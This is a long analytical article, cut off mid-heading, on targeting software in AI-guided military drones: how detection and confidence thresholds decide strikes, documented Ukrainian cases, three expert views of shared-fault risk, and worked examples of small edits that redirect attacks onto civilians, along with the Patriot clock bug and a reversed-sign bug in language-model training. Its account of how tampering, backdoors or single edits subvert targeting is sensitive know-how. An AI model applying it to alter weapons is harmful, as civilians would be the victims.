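# Cyberattacks and Small Software Faults in AI-Targeted Military Drones

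## How a drone's software chooses what to attack

An AI-targeted military drone is an uncrewed aircraft with a camera, a warhead and a small computer whose software recognises objects in the camera's picture. In most of these drones, a person chooses the target and the software only steers the aircraft to it. In a few, the software also chooses the target. A weapon's targeting software is the code, settings and trained model that together decide what it attacks. This software can contain mistakes, and intruders may be able to tamper with it. Many drones may also run identical copies, which raises the fear that one small programming mistake or malicious edit could make a large number of them attack the wrong people.

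Most of the public evidence about these weapons comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions there on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Hitting one target with one small drone typically takes three to six people. It also takes a data link, the radio connection between a drone and its operator, and jamming along the front stops many radio-controlled drones before they reach their targets. Both armies therefore want software that can finish an attack without the link.

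### From camera image to impact

Before launching a drone to look for military trucks, a crew loads a route, a set of terrain pictures and the limits of the area in which the drone may attack. During the flight, the software compares the ground below with the stored pictures to work out where the drone is, since jamming often blocks satellite navigation. This matching is only for navigation and doesn't choose a target. Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched images of terrain in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN.

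Targeting starts once the drone is over the search area. Each camera frame is a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of every point. In the first step, detection, a neural network, which is in effect a very long calculation, uses the grid to draw a rectangle around each thing that looks like a separate object. In the second step, classification, which many designs carry out in the same pass, the network gives each rectangle a score for every category it has learned, perhaps 0.82 for "military truck", 0.11 for "bus" and almost zero for "person". The highest score is called the confidence score. A score of 0.82 can be read as an 82 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked the network's scores against real outcomes in similar conditions. A network can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data.

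The scores depend on the model weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how a neural network classifies an image. Developers show the network thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts the weights until the scores mostly match the labels. No programmer writes down what a truck looks like. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, explained that learning from examples lets the system handle situations nobody anticipated, but also means no one can fully predict what it might do. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said the software compares the camera's image with examples loaded earlier and does not "understand" the situation as an operator would.

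A high score is not yet an attack. Between the two stands a rule in ordinary code. In a simple form:

*Attack permitted only if* (category is on the target list) *and* (confidence score ≥ confidence threshold) *and* (object is inside the permitted area).

The target list holds the kinds of object the software is allowed to attack, and the confidence threshold is the score a detection must reach before the software acts on it. With military trucks on the list and a threshold of 0.80, the object that scored 0.82 passes. A truck at 0.78 does not, nor does a bus at 0.97, nor a truck at 0.99 on the wrong side of the boundary. (The numbers are invented. Armies do not publish theirs, and a real rule may add conditions, such as the same detection in several frames running.)

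Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but attack more things that are not targets. The number of mistaken attacks also depends on how many non-targets the drone passes over. Suppose it passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military trucks and the rest are civilian, and the rule lets through 90 per cent of the military trucks and 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles. It will permit attacks on 9 military trucks and about 10 civilian vehicles. The same network and threshold would produce hardly any such errors over a road that only soldiers use. The area where the drone is permitted to attack can therefore matter as much to civilians as the network's accuracy.

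Once the rule permits an attack, tracking code follows the rectangle around the target from frame to frame, and guidance code adjusts the motors or control surfaces to keep the drone heading for the target until impact. Guidance can fail on its own, so a drone may pick the target its makers intended and still fly into something else.

The chain combines written code, settings and learned weights, which differ in how easily a person can inspect them. Programmers write the rule, the tracker and the steering as code, which other programmers can read. The threshold, the target list and the permitted area are settings, a few values that someone can change without rewriting the code. The weights may be millions of numbers, and hardly any of them means anything to a reader on its own. Anyone who opens the settings can see whether "bus" is on the target list. But if the weights make buses look like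 military trucks, a person can find the mistake only by observing how the network behaves, and might not find it even then.

### Who picks the target

Two drones with the same airframe, camera and computer can leave very different decisions to people.

| | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | Data link in the last seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Operator | Operator | Essential |
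| Last-stage guidance | Operator | Software | Not needed |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software | Not needed, though some have one for supervision |

Last-stage guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, is software that steers a drone onto a target a person has already chosen. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

That wording follows the two definitions that most governments and campaigners start from. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person launches the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised "target profile". The list, the threshold and the learned weights together amount to such a profile. The ICRC (2026) concluded in its March position paper that whoever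 launches such a weapon cannot know beforehand which person or object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

The American definition is nearly identical. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, including their testing and approval, counts a weapon as autonomous if after activation it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the directive still defines an operator as a person.

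Neither definition mentions AI. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the standard wording also covers missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades. (The US Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes mines.) They also consider the definition agreed by government experts in the Geneva treaty talks in 2026 too broad. The fear about small software changes concerns the narrower group of weapons that recognise targets with a trained model.

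People also describe human control by the human's place in a "loop" of finding, deciding and striking. A human is in the loop if the weapon attacks only after a person approves. For example, the Odessa Journal reports that an operator of Ukraine's interceptor drones watches incoming aircraft, selects one and authorises the attack, and the software then guides the interceptor to it. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. Defences against a mass of incoming missiles can work this way, because approving each shot would take too long. A human is out of the loop if nobody can step in after the weapon is activated.

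Terms such as "human in the loop" can blur the difference between choosing a target and being able to call off the attack. When jamming cuts the link to a drone under last-stage guidance, nobody can call the drone back for the last few seconds, even if a child walks into view. Most people would still say that a human was in the loop, because a person chose the target.

### What is in use now

Both sides in Ukraine routinely use last-stage guidance. The Ukrainian defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said a human decides whether to use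 the technology. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a module for as little as $150 that adds target lock to another maker's drone, and it claims hit rates two to five times higher.

Drones that pick their own targets are rarer and much harder to count. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian government on defence technology, wrote in July 2026 about a Russian Molniya-type drone that carried only a camera and a computer. He had previously seen that setup only in another Russian model, the V2U. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, which relayed his post, also reports his view that both armies are at an early stage of testing self-targeting in combat. Later that year he reported dozens of such Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. That count comes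 from one official, and a drone flying without a link to an operator may only be following landmarks to a fixed point rather than choosing its own target.

Independent analysts have not settled whether fully autonomous drones are already in use. CSIS says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia's V2U coming closest, but a few pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are consistent only if the first uses a much stricter standard. It seems to, since it requires a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and works out how to strike. A drone that flies a preset route and then picks whichever fuel tank its camera recognises does not meet that standard, but it does meet the Red Cross and Pentagon definitions of an autonomous weapon.

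Ukraine has also run tests, against fuel storage sites and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the tests killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends. The US Air Force had received its first two Collaborative Combat Aircraft by late September. It describes these uncrewed jets, which are meant to fly alongside fighters, as semi-autonomous. One of the two competing designs has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight, according to the Hindustan Times, so the same aircraft can behave differently with no change to its hardware.

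### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

About six Molniyas, small fixed-wing drones, flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One missed and struck the wall of a block of flats, close to where people had taken shelter. The explosion killed three people: a student aged 19, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

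The newspaper published its investigation on 24 August. Kramer, citing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the debris, reported that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that, near the station, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted. Ukrainian officials said this let them view the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of object its makers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

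The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was flying the drone. They do not show that it picked its own target, because a drone heading for preset coordinates would look the same from the ground. A powerful onboard computer makes self-targeting plausible, but the drone could have used one for navigation alone. The case for self-targeting depends on the code, and the only account of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters photographed the modules inside two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were, but not what software they had run. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) observes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

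Other evidence suggests that such drones exist. Before the attack, Ukraine had found similar wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. Three days after the attack, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that Ukrainian forces had shot down an AI-equipped Molniya, though that report also relies on a Ukrainian official.

It is unclear why the drone missed. It crashed into the wall while trying to navigate towards the station, which sounds more like a failure of guidance than of classification, though a misread image could have sent it the wrong way. Its intended target was civilian either way. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose propane tanks as one of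 the drone's targets, and it hit something else on the way. This failure differs from one in which targeting software comes to treat the wrong people as targets.

### The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar

An earlier case became public only in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described it to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said his side had sent ten quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". The drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*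 (2026) places the test near the contested town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

The only source for this account is a man who makes drones for a living. Nobody watched the attack, so the crews inferred the result from what lay on the ground afterwards, and many other weapons on that front could have killed two soldiers and wrecked a truck. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a human. If Kokhanovskyy meant "everything" literally, the target list excluded almost nothing, and the safety of civilians and friendly soldiers depended on where the drones were sent.

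No published account of Zaporizhzhia or the 2024 test mentions hacking or a faulty software change. As far as anyone has reported, the drones in both cases were running the software their own side intended.

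## Three views of the danger and the questions that divide them

Neither of those cases shows what happens when targeting software goes wrong, so the evidence for the argument about small changes has to come from older weapons and other industries. People read that evidence in three ways. Some think the danger is inherent in the weapon, and care can reduce it but never remove it. Others think armies can manage it much as they manage other dangerous equipment. And some think that letting software choose targets can make a drone safer, because nobody can seize a drone by radio if it has no receiver, and because people make mistakes too.

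### The danger comes with the weapon

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes the fullest argument for this view. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had earlier led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He leaves law and morality aside, grants that the weapon works properly under most conditions, and asks how much harm it does on the rare occasions when it fails. The Pentagon calls this harm an "unintended engagement", an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack.

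He compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars, two real and two imaginary, and supposes that all four mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew has already picked, so it has little chance to find anything else, and a crew that sees one go astray can stop firing. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which gives it many more chances to find a wrong target. Its crew may be unable to call it back, but each Harpy can hit only one thing. An imaginary reusable drone that asks a person before every shot is about as safe as the HARM. Without that person, the drone can keep firing at the wrong things until it runs out of missiles, perhaps across thousands of miles. The harm from the same fault therefore depends on how much the weapon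 can do before someone corrects it.

Weapons of one type run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a shared fault, a defect present in many units that makes them fail together. Soldiers also shoot the wrong people, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake in the same way. He calls the worst outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. Of the causes he lists, hacking and exploitation of the weapon's predictable behavior require an enemy, but unexpected interactions with the surroundings and simple malfunctions or software errors do not.

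In his paper's clearest example of a shared fault, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Nobody was harmed. The date line's location was well known, but no test had revealed what the software would do there.

Testing finds many such flaws, but Scharre argues that it can't find them all. Programmers leave on average 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave more than 2,000 errors. Most would presumably do no harm, but nobody can test every combination of conditions to find the ones that would. Neural networks make the problem harder, because their mistakes can be very different from human ones. Scharre cites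 an experiment with networks that usually recognised objects about as well as people do. They identified static and wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

He takes the rest of the argument from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied disasters such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow held that some systems are so complex, and pass a failure from one part to the next so quickly, that accidents in them are "normal", meaning that they are rare but will happen over enough years. A weapon that wrongly attacks its own side only once in 10,000 encounters would still do so hundreds of times in a campaign with millions of encounters.

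His main military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a Patriot mistook a British Tornado for a radar-hunting missile. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed, and the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. On 2 April, a Patriot displayed a missile that did not exist, probably because of radio interference. The operator switched the system from standby to ready, either not knowing or forgetting that it would then fire automatically in its current mode. It fired and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The shootdowns were two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that campaign.

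People failed to prevent either shootdown, but Scharre credits them with halting the system afterwards. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have destroyed many more aircraft, since the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred. The day after that loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. The record is a little less favourable to human control than Scharre suggests, because the second shootdown happened even though the army had put its Patriots on standby after the first.

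This argument only partly applies to the small strike drones in Ukraine. A Molniya destroys itself in its attack, so like a Harpy it can strike only one wrong target, and the point about ammunition hardly matters. A fault in these drones can cause large-scale harm only if many of them share it and crews keep launching them before anyone notices.

In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that most drones in Ukraine were still under remote control and did not work together. He expected coordinated swarms to develop over several decades, along with strong pressure to remove human approval in at least some kinds of fighting, because the side that waits for it may lose to a faster one. He still thought autonomous weapons might be acceptable for some battlefield uses. He also still worried about testing, because a system that does well in trials has not yet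 faced a real enemy, whose behaviour nobody can know beforehand.

### Attackers, and the case for a ban

Hacking is only one item on Scharre's list, but it is the main subject of Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She points out that a whole class of ordinary weapons can also share a software flaw, but she worries that the flaw may go unnoticed for longer in an autonomous weapon, because its operators are further away and interact with it less.

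Operators may have no way to tell whether someone has tampered with a drone that is out of contact. Odd behaviour is a weaker warning than in a simpler machine, because software that learns sometimes does surprising things that turn out well, and operators who get used to surprises are less likely to see them as a sign of trouble. The tampering may also have happened long before launch. Armies buy much of their hardware and software from civilian firms, and any part may contain an accidental flaw or a deliberate backdoor.

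Vignard also describes the drawbacks of giving different weapons different software to avoid a shared fault. Programs from different suppliers may interact unpredictably, possibly causing one side's weapons to attack each other, and testing all the combinations is slow and expensive. Uniform software makes it easier for weapons to work together, but any weakness in it affects them all. A single successful attack could take a whole class of weapons out of use while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an enemy.

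Scharre's remedy is to combine people and machines, so that software does the precise work and a person approves each attack, as an operator did with the shot at the Tornado. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) accepts his view that accidents are inevitable but argues that such teams are not enough. Aerospace research has found that more automation can increase users' workload and make it hard for them to understand what the machine is doing.

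Anyone who believes all this might conclude that states should ban such weapons, although Scharre doesn't. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't make that distinction, however accurate the weapon is on average. The Red Cross therefore wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. On this argument, the person who launches the weapon must be able to answer for that particular attack.

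It is hard to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Scharre warns against calling complex systems unpredictable, since they may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, even though their makers lack confidence about every condition. A ban on weapons that nobody can verify under all conditions would cover much existing military software. A narrower ban would need to set a limit on uncertainty, and two engineers could disagree about whether a drone exceeds it even with the same test results. UNIDIR also describes opponents of a ban who consider it unrealistic to expect states to give up the technology, and who see the danger as a lasting one to be managed, as the world has managed nuclear weapons.

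### Armies can manage the danger

Larry Lewis made the case for management in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), a study for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy. Lewis thought the public debate focused on the wrong issues. As a warning, he recalled Tony Hayward, who took over the oil company BP in 2007, promised to put safety first and made employees use lids on their coffee cups while walking, but BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010.

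Lewis judged the real military risk from the four most common concerns to be low. These concerns are that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are illegal, that nobody would be accountable for what they do, and that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. He doesn't discuss hacking or shared faults anywhere in the study, so his verdict is sometimes relevant to Scharre's argument but does not answer it.

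Lewis argues that a weapon never acts outside a larger process. Engineers and testers work on it for years, lawyers review it, instructors train its users, and commanders decide where and under what rules to use it. Each stage gives someone a chance to find a fault or limit the harm it can do. If a weapon's software confuses armed fighters with civilians who carry guns for self-defence, the army can keep the weapon out of places where both are present. It can still use the weapon against incoming missiles, whose speed and path set them apart from airliners. A weapon that can't distinguish military from civilian targets in any setting is already unlawful to use, and the legal review should reveal that.

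He supports this with evidence from the war in Afghanistan, where the weapons had human operators. Analysts studied several hundred incidents in which the NATO-led force had harmed civilians, and identified the main causes of harm from airstrikes, checkpoints, artillery fire and vehicle movements. Commanders changed their orders, tactics and training, and the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time. Much of the improvement came from making decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make under pressure. The analysis also led the force to correct a weakness in its orders that had remained through four earlier versions.

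That is good evidence that an army can learn from its mistakes, but the learning took hundreds of them. The method suits errors that recur over months. If many drones attacked the wrong people on the same day, the army would learn only after the harm was done.

Lewis did not think autonomous weapons were safe, and his own list of real dangers is closer to Scharre's than his verdict suggests:

- A weapon that is out of contact gives people fewer chances to notice and correct a misunderstanding.
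- Nobody may be there to overrule the software when its information conflicts, or when all of it points to the same wrong answer.
- Ordinary test methods suit software that follows fixed rules. A system that goes on learning may no longer be the one that the testers approved.
- Training images may give a biased picture of what the weapon will meet.
- Operators may trust the weapon too much, or use it for a job its makers never intended.

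He proposes a countermeasure for each, such as new test methods, better training or comparing data from several systems. So he and Scharre agree on many of the ways a weapon can fail, and differ mainly over how much danger remains after an army has done its best.

Their accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown show how that difference arises. According to Lewis, the computer mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile, and the operator approved the attack despite having information that it was not one. He treats this as overconfidence, which exercises can correct. In Scharre's more detailed version, the operator never knowingly ordered that shot, and army investigators could not work out why the missile hit the aircraft. Training can do much less about a failure that nobody can explain than about overconfidence.

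### What has changed since 2018

When Lewis wrote, no weapon had yet needed the senior review that the Pentagon's directive requires for certain autonomous weapons. He saw AI that helps analysts sort drone video as the more mature technology. The Pentagon has since rewritten the directive, and officials and developers in Ukraine now describe drones that choose their own targets in combat.

The process he relied on was also slow. A major American weapons programme took an average of 91 months to go from the first study of needs to a usable system, and he thought much of this delay improved quality. That pace is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's $150 target-lock modules, or with an American jet that has switched autonomy software in mid-flight. Approval of such an aircraft may mean little unless it covers every version of every program.

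None of this shows that wartime developers skip testing, and Ukraine held trials of AI guidance in September 2026. But trials of that kind measure whether a drone hits its intended target. To learn whether it would avoid a civilian vehicle, such as a bus, testers have to include one in the trial. Lewis's case is strongest for an army that runs both kinds of test and has time to act on the results.

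### Autonomy can lower the danger

An enemy can try to jam a drone's radio orders with noise or, if the link is poorly protected, send false ones. Neither attack works on a drone with no radio receiver, such as those investigators say they found in Zaporizhzhia. Vignard notes that some people see jamming as a reason to want more autonomous weapons, since an arsenal that can fight without its radio links is harder to disable. Both armies in Ukraine have acted on that reasoning by fitting drones with guidance for the last stage of flight.

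Scharre considered the further step of cutting the link on purpose to keep hackers out, and called it "a strange choice". Removing the radio blocks one route for hackers, but malicious software can still reach the drone during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and then nobody can take back control or give the drone a new task. This makes an intrusion somewhat less likely but potentially far more harmful, and he expects the added harm to outweigh the reduced likelihood in most cases. An enemy can also still try to deceive the drone through its camera.

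His answer depends on a usable link, and near the front in Ukraine there often isn't one. Even there, the case for doing without a link is stronger for last-stage guidance, where a person has already chosen the target, than for an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon gains further protection from jamming while it searches for a target, but a person no longer chooses that target.

The other argument for autonomy is that people make mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban was therefore premature. Lewis partly agrees, despite the dangers he lists. Soldiers who mistake civilians for fighters are a significant cause of civilian deaths, and he thinks software could reduce such mistakes. It could also monitor a target area and warn when more civilians are present than the planners assumed. He suggests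 that the legal duty to take all feasible precautions might even require a state to use autonomous weapons in settings where it could show that they put civilians at less risk than soldiers do.

A working example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software blocks it from firing into the airspace around friendly aircraft. Scharre considers that safeguard more precise and reliable than a person watching the sky, but a person still confirms each target before C-RAM fires. In most of Lewis's examples, the software similarly warns or restrains a person. They are good evidence for using software to check people's decisions, but much weaker evidence for removing the people.

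The comparison with human error also omits shared faults. Software could make half as many mistakes as soldiers over a year and still make most of them in one afternoon, in every drone that received the same faulty file. Arkin and Scharre could therefore both be right about the same drone, since Arkin's argument concerns the yearly total and Scharre's concerns many drones failing at once.

### The argument as a chain of five claims

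For one small change to turn many drones on the wrong people, five things must be true:

1. A small change to the targeting software is enough to make a drone attack the wrong thing.
2. An attacker or an accident can introduce that change.
3. Tests miss it.
4. It spreads to many drones.
5. Nobody stops the drones in time.

Few writers address all five directly, so parts of the following table are inferences from their arguments.

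| Claim | "The danger comes with the weapon" | "Armies can manage it" | "Autonomy can lower it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A small change is enough | Accepts that minor faults can have grave results | Leaves this open | Leaves this open |
| 2. An attacker or accident can introduce it | Accepts both | Accepts accidents and says little about attackers | Accepts accidents, but expects fewer attacks if there is no radio |
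| 3. Tests miss it | Accepts, since some faults always get through | Accepts for today's tests, but expects better ones to find more | Asks only that the software make fewer mistakes than people |
| 4. It spreads | Accepts, because the copies are identical | Says little | Must accept it for software loaded before launch |
| 5. Nobody stops it in time | Accepts for weapons that need no human approval | Largely rejects, because other checks limit the harm | Must accept it for a drone in flight without a link |

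Even those who think the danger is inherent have reason to doubt the first claim. Perrow's accidents usually combine several small failures. The Tornado's crew died because the computer, the identification system and the operator all failed, and any one of them could have saved the aircraft by working correctly. Perrow's theory explains why accidents keep happening, but it doesn't show that a single change can cause one. Whether it can depends on how many independent checks could stop a wrong score from leading to an attack, and a cheap drone with no operator may have very few.

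The disaster can happen only if all five claims hold, so an army can prevent it by reliably making any one of them false, though some mistaken attacks may still occur. The claims are not independent, however. An attacker who knows how the army tests its drones can choose a change that those tests will miss, so when the second claim holds because of a cyberattack, the third is more likely to hold too. Ordinary tests have a better chance of finding an accidental fault, because nobody designed it to evade them.

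But either an attack or an accident could satisfy the second claim, and perfect security against intruders would prevent only the attack. An authorised programmer could introduce the same change by entering the wrong confidence threshold in a routine update.

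## Can one small change make a drone attack the wrong thing?

A threshold is one number, and mistyping it would leave the rest of the drone's software working as before. The drone would still navigate, track objects and steer into them. What it attacked would depend on the size of the error, the other conditions in the rule and what else was in the area.

### An invented rule and three edits

All the numbers in this example are invented. A drone follows this rule:

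The drone may attack only if the network classes the object as an armoured vehicle with at least 0.90 confidence and the object is in the permitted area.

In that area the drone sees 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military armoured vehicles and 980 are civilian, mostly cars, tractors and buses. At 0.90 the rule accepts 80 per cent of the military objects (16) and 0.1 per cent of the civilian ones (about 1), so about 1 in 17 of the objects it accepts is civilian.

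Now a programmer types 0.60 instead of 0.90. The rule accepts 95 per cent of the military objects, or 19, and 2 per cent of the civilian ones, or about 20. The drone finds three more armoured vehicles than before, but about 20 of the 39 objects it accepts are civilian, because civilian objects far outnumber military ones.

Another possible mistake is to write "or" instead of "and" just before the condition about the area. An object then qualifies if it meets either condition. All 1,000 objects are in the area, so all 1,000 qualify, however the network classifies them. The boundary also no longer protects people outside it, because a confident classification is now enough for an object to qualify anywhere.

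The last edit inverts the target list, so the software rejects anything it confidently classes as an armoured vehicle and accepts everything else in the area as a target. This includes all 983 objects that the original rule rejected, of which four are armoured vehicles the network failed to recognise and about 979 are civilian.

| Version of the rule | Military objects it accepts (of 20) | Civilian objects it accepts (of 980) | Chance that a single attack is wrong |
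|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 0.90 | 16 | about 1 | about 6% |
| Threshold 0.60 | 19 | about 20 | about 51% |
| "Or" before the area condition | 20 | 980 | 98% |
| Inverted target list | 4 | about 979 | over 99% |

A single-use drone can attack only one of the 39 objects that the 0.60 rule accepts. The last column gives the chance that it attacks a civilian object, assuming it meets the objects in random order and attacks the first one that qualifies. An army that launched 100 such drones over similar areas could expect about 6 wrong attacks under the 0.90 rule and about 51 under the 0.60 rule.

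Whether one edit is enough to make a drone attack the wrong thing depends partly on the rest of the code. The threshold error, for example, would have less effect if the software surveyed the whole area first and then picked the object with the highest score for "armoured vehicle". It would pick the same object at 0.60 as at 0.90, because lowering the threshold doesn't change which score is highest.

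Many equally small edits would make the drone attack less often. Raising the threshold to 0.99 makes it miss more targets but also make fewer mistaken attacks. Typing 90 instead of 0.90 stops every attack, since no score exceeds 1. The opposite mix-up is dangerous. If the network's scores ran from 0 to 100 and the threshold stayed at 0.90, the rule would accept every object whose likeliest category was "armoured vehicle", even if the network's confidence was low.

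### A clock error and a reversed sign

Errors as small as these have caused real systems to fail. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer handled time.

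The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer multiplied that count by 0.1 to convert it into seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 never end, just as the digits of one third never end in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 binary digits, so it cut off the rest.

The loss was tiny. According to GAO, the clock was wrong by 0.0034 seconds after one hour. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. The Dhahran battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

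3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO puts the clock error at 0.3433 seconds. Multiplying that error by the missile's speed gives the distance the radar's search window had shifted off the missile. GAO gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be nearer 575 metres. Either distance was far too large. GAO estimates that a shift of 137 metres, which the system reached after about 20 hours, was enough to put the missile outside the window. The radar therefore searched the wrong part of the sky and found no target.

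The Army already knew that something was wrong, because on 11 February it had received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

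Dhahran is good evidence that a tiny error can kill, but it differs from the feared drone disaster in two ways. The Patriot failed to fire, whereas people fear drones will hit the wrong thing. Also, a faulty edit did not cause the failure. The Patriot's makers had designed it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to run for only a few hours in one place. The imprecise conversion did little harm until the Army used the system against faster missiles and left it on for days. An army could make the same kind of mistake with drones without changing their software, for example by moving them from an empty front line to a busy road.

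A closer match to the inverted target list comes from early work on language models at OpenAI. It is history by now, since both the models and the training methods have changed a great deal. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a model to continue pieces of text in a cheerful tone. The training program tried to make this total as large as possible:

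*reward for cheerful text − penalty for straying from natural language*

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole total would have rewarded the model for writing gloomy text and also for straying from natural language, and the result would have been gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. On the likeliest reading of their short account, the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and left this:

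*− reward for cheerful text − penalty for straying from natural language*

So the model learned to write fluent text that was as negative as possible. The team described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The error harmed nobody, and it spoiled a training run rather than a finished product. But it shows that a fault can change a model's aim and leave it otherwise competent, instead of making it produce nonsense. A targeting system could fail in the same way if a programmer listed two categories in the wrong order, so that the software read the network's score for "bus" as its score for "armoured vehicle". The drone would then attack buses, even though the network could still tell them from armoured vehicles as well as before.

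Researchers still study reversed preferences in training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents a method that estimates, for each example, the chance that the person who judged it recorded the wrong preference. Such mistakes are more likely when the answers are long and tiring to read. Scattered wrong labels make a model less accurate, but they are a milder problem than a reversed sign, which trains the model against every correct label.

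### One altered bit in the learned weights

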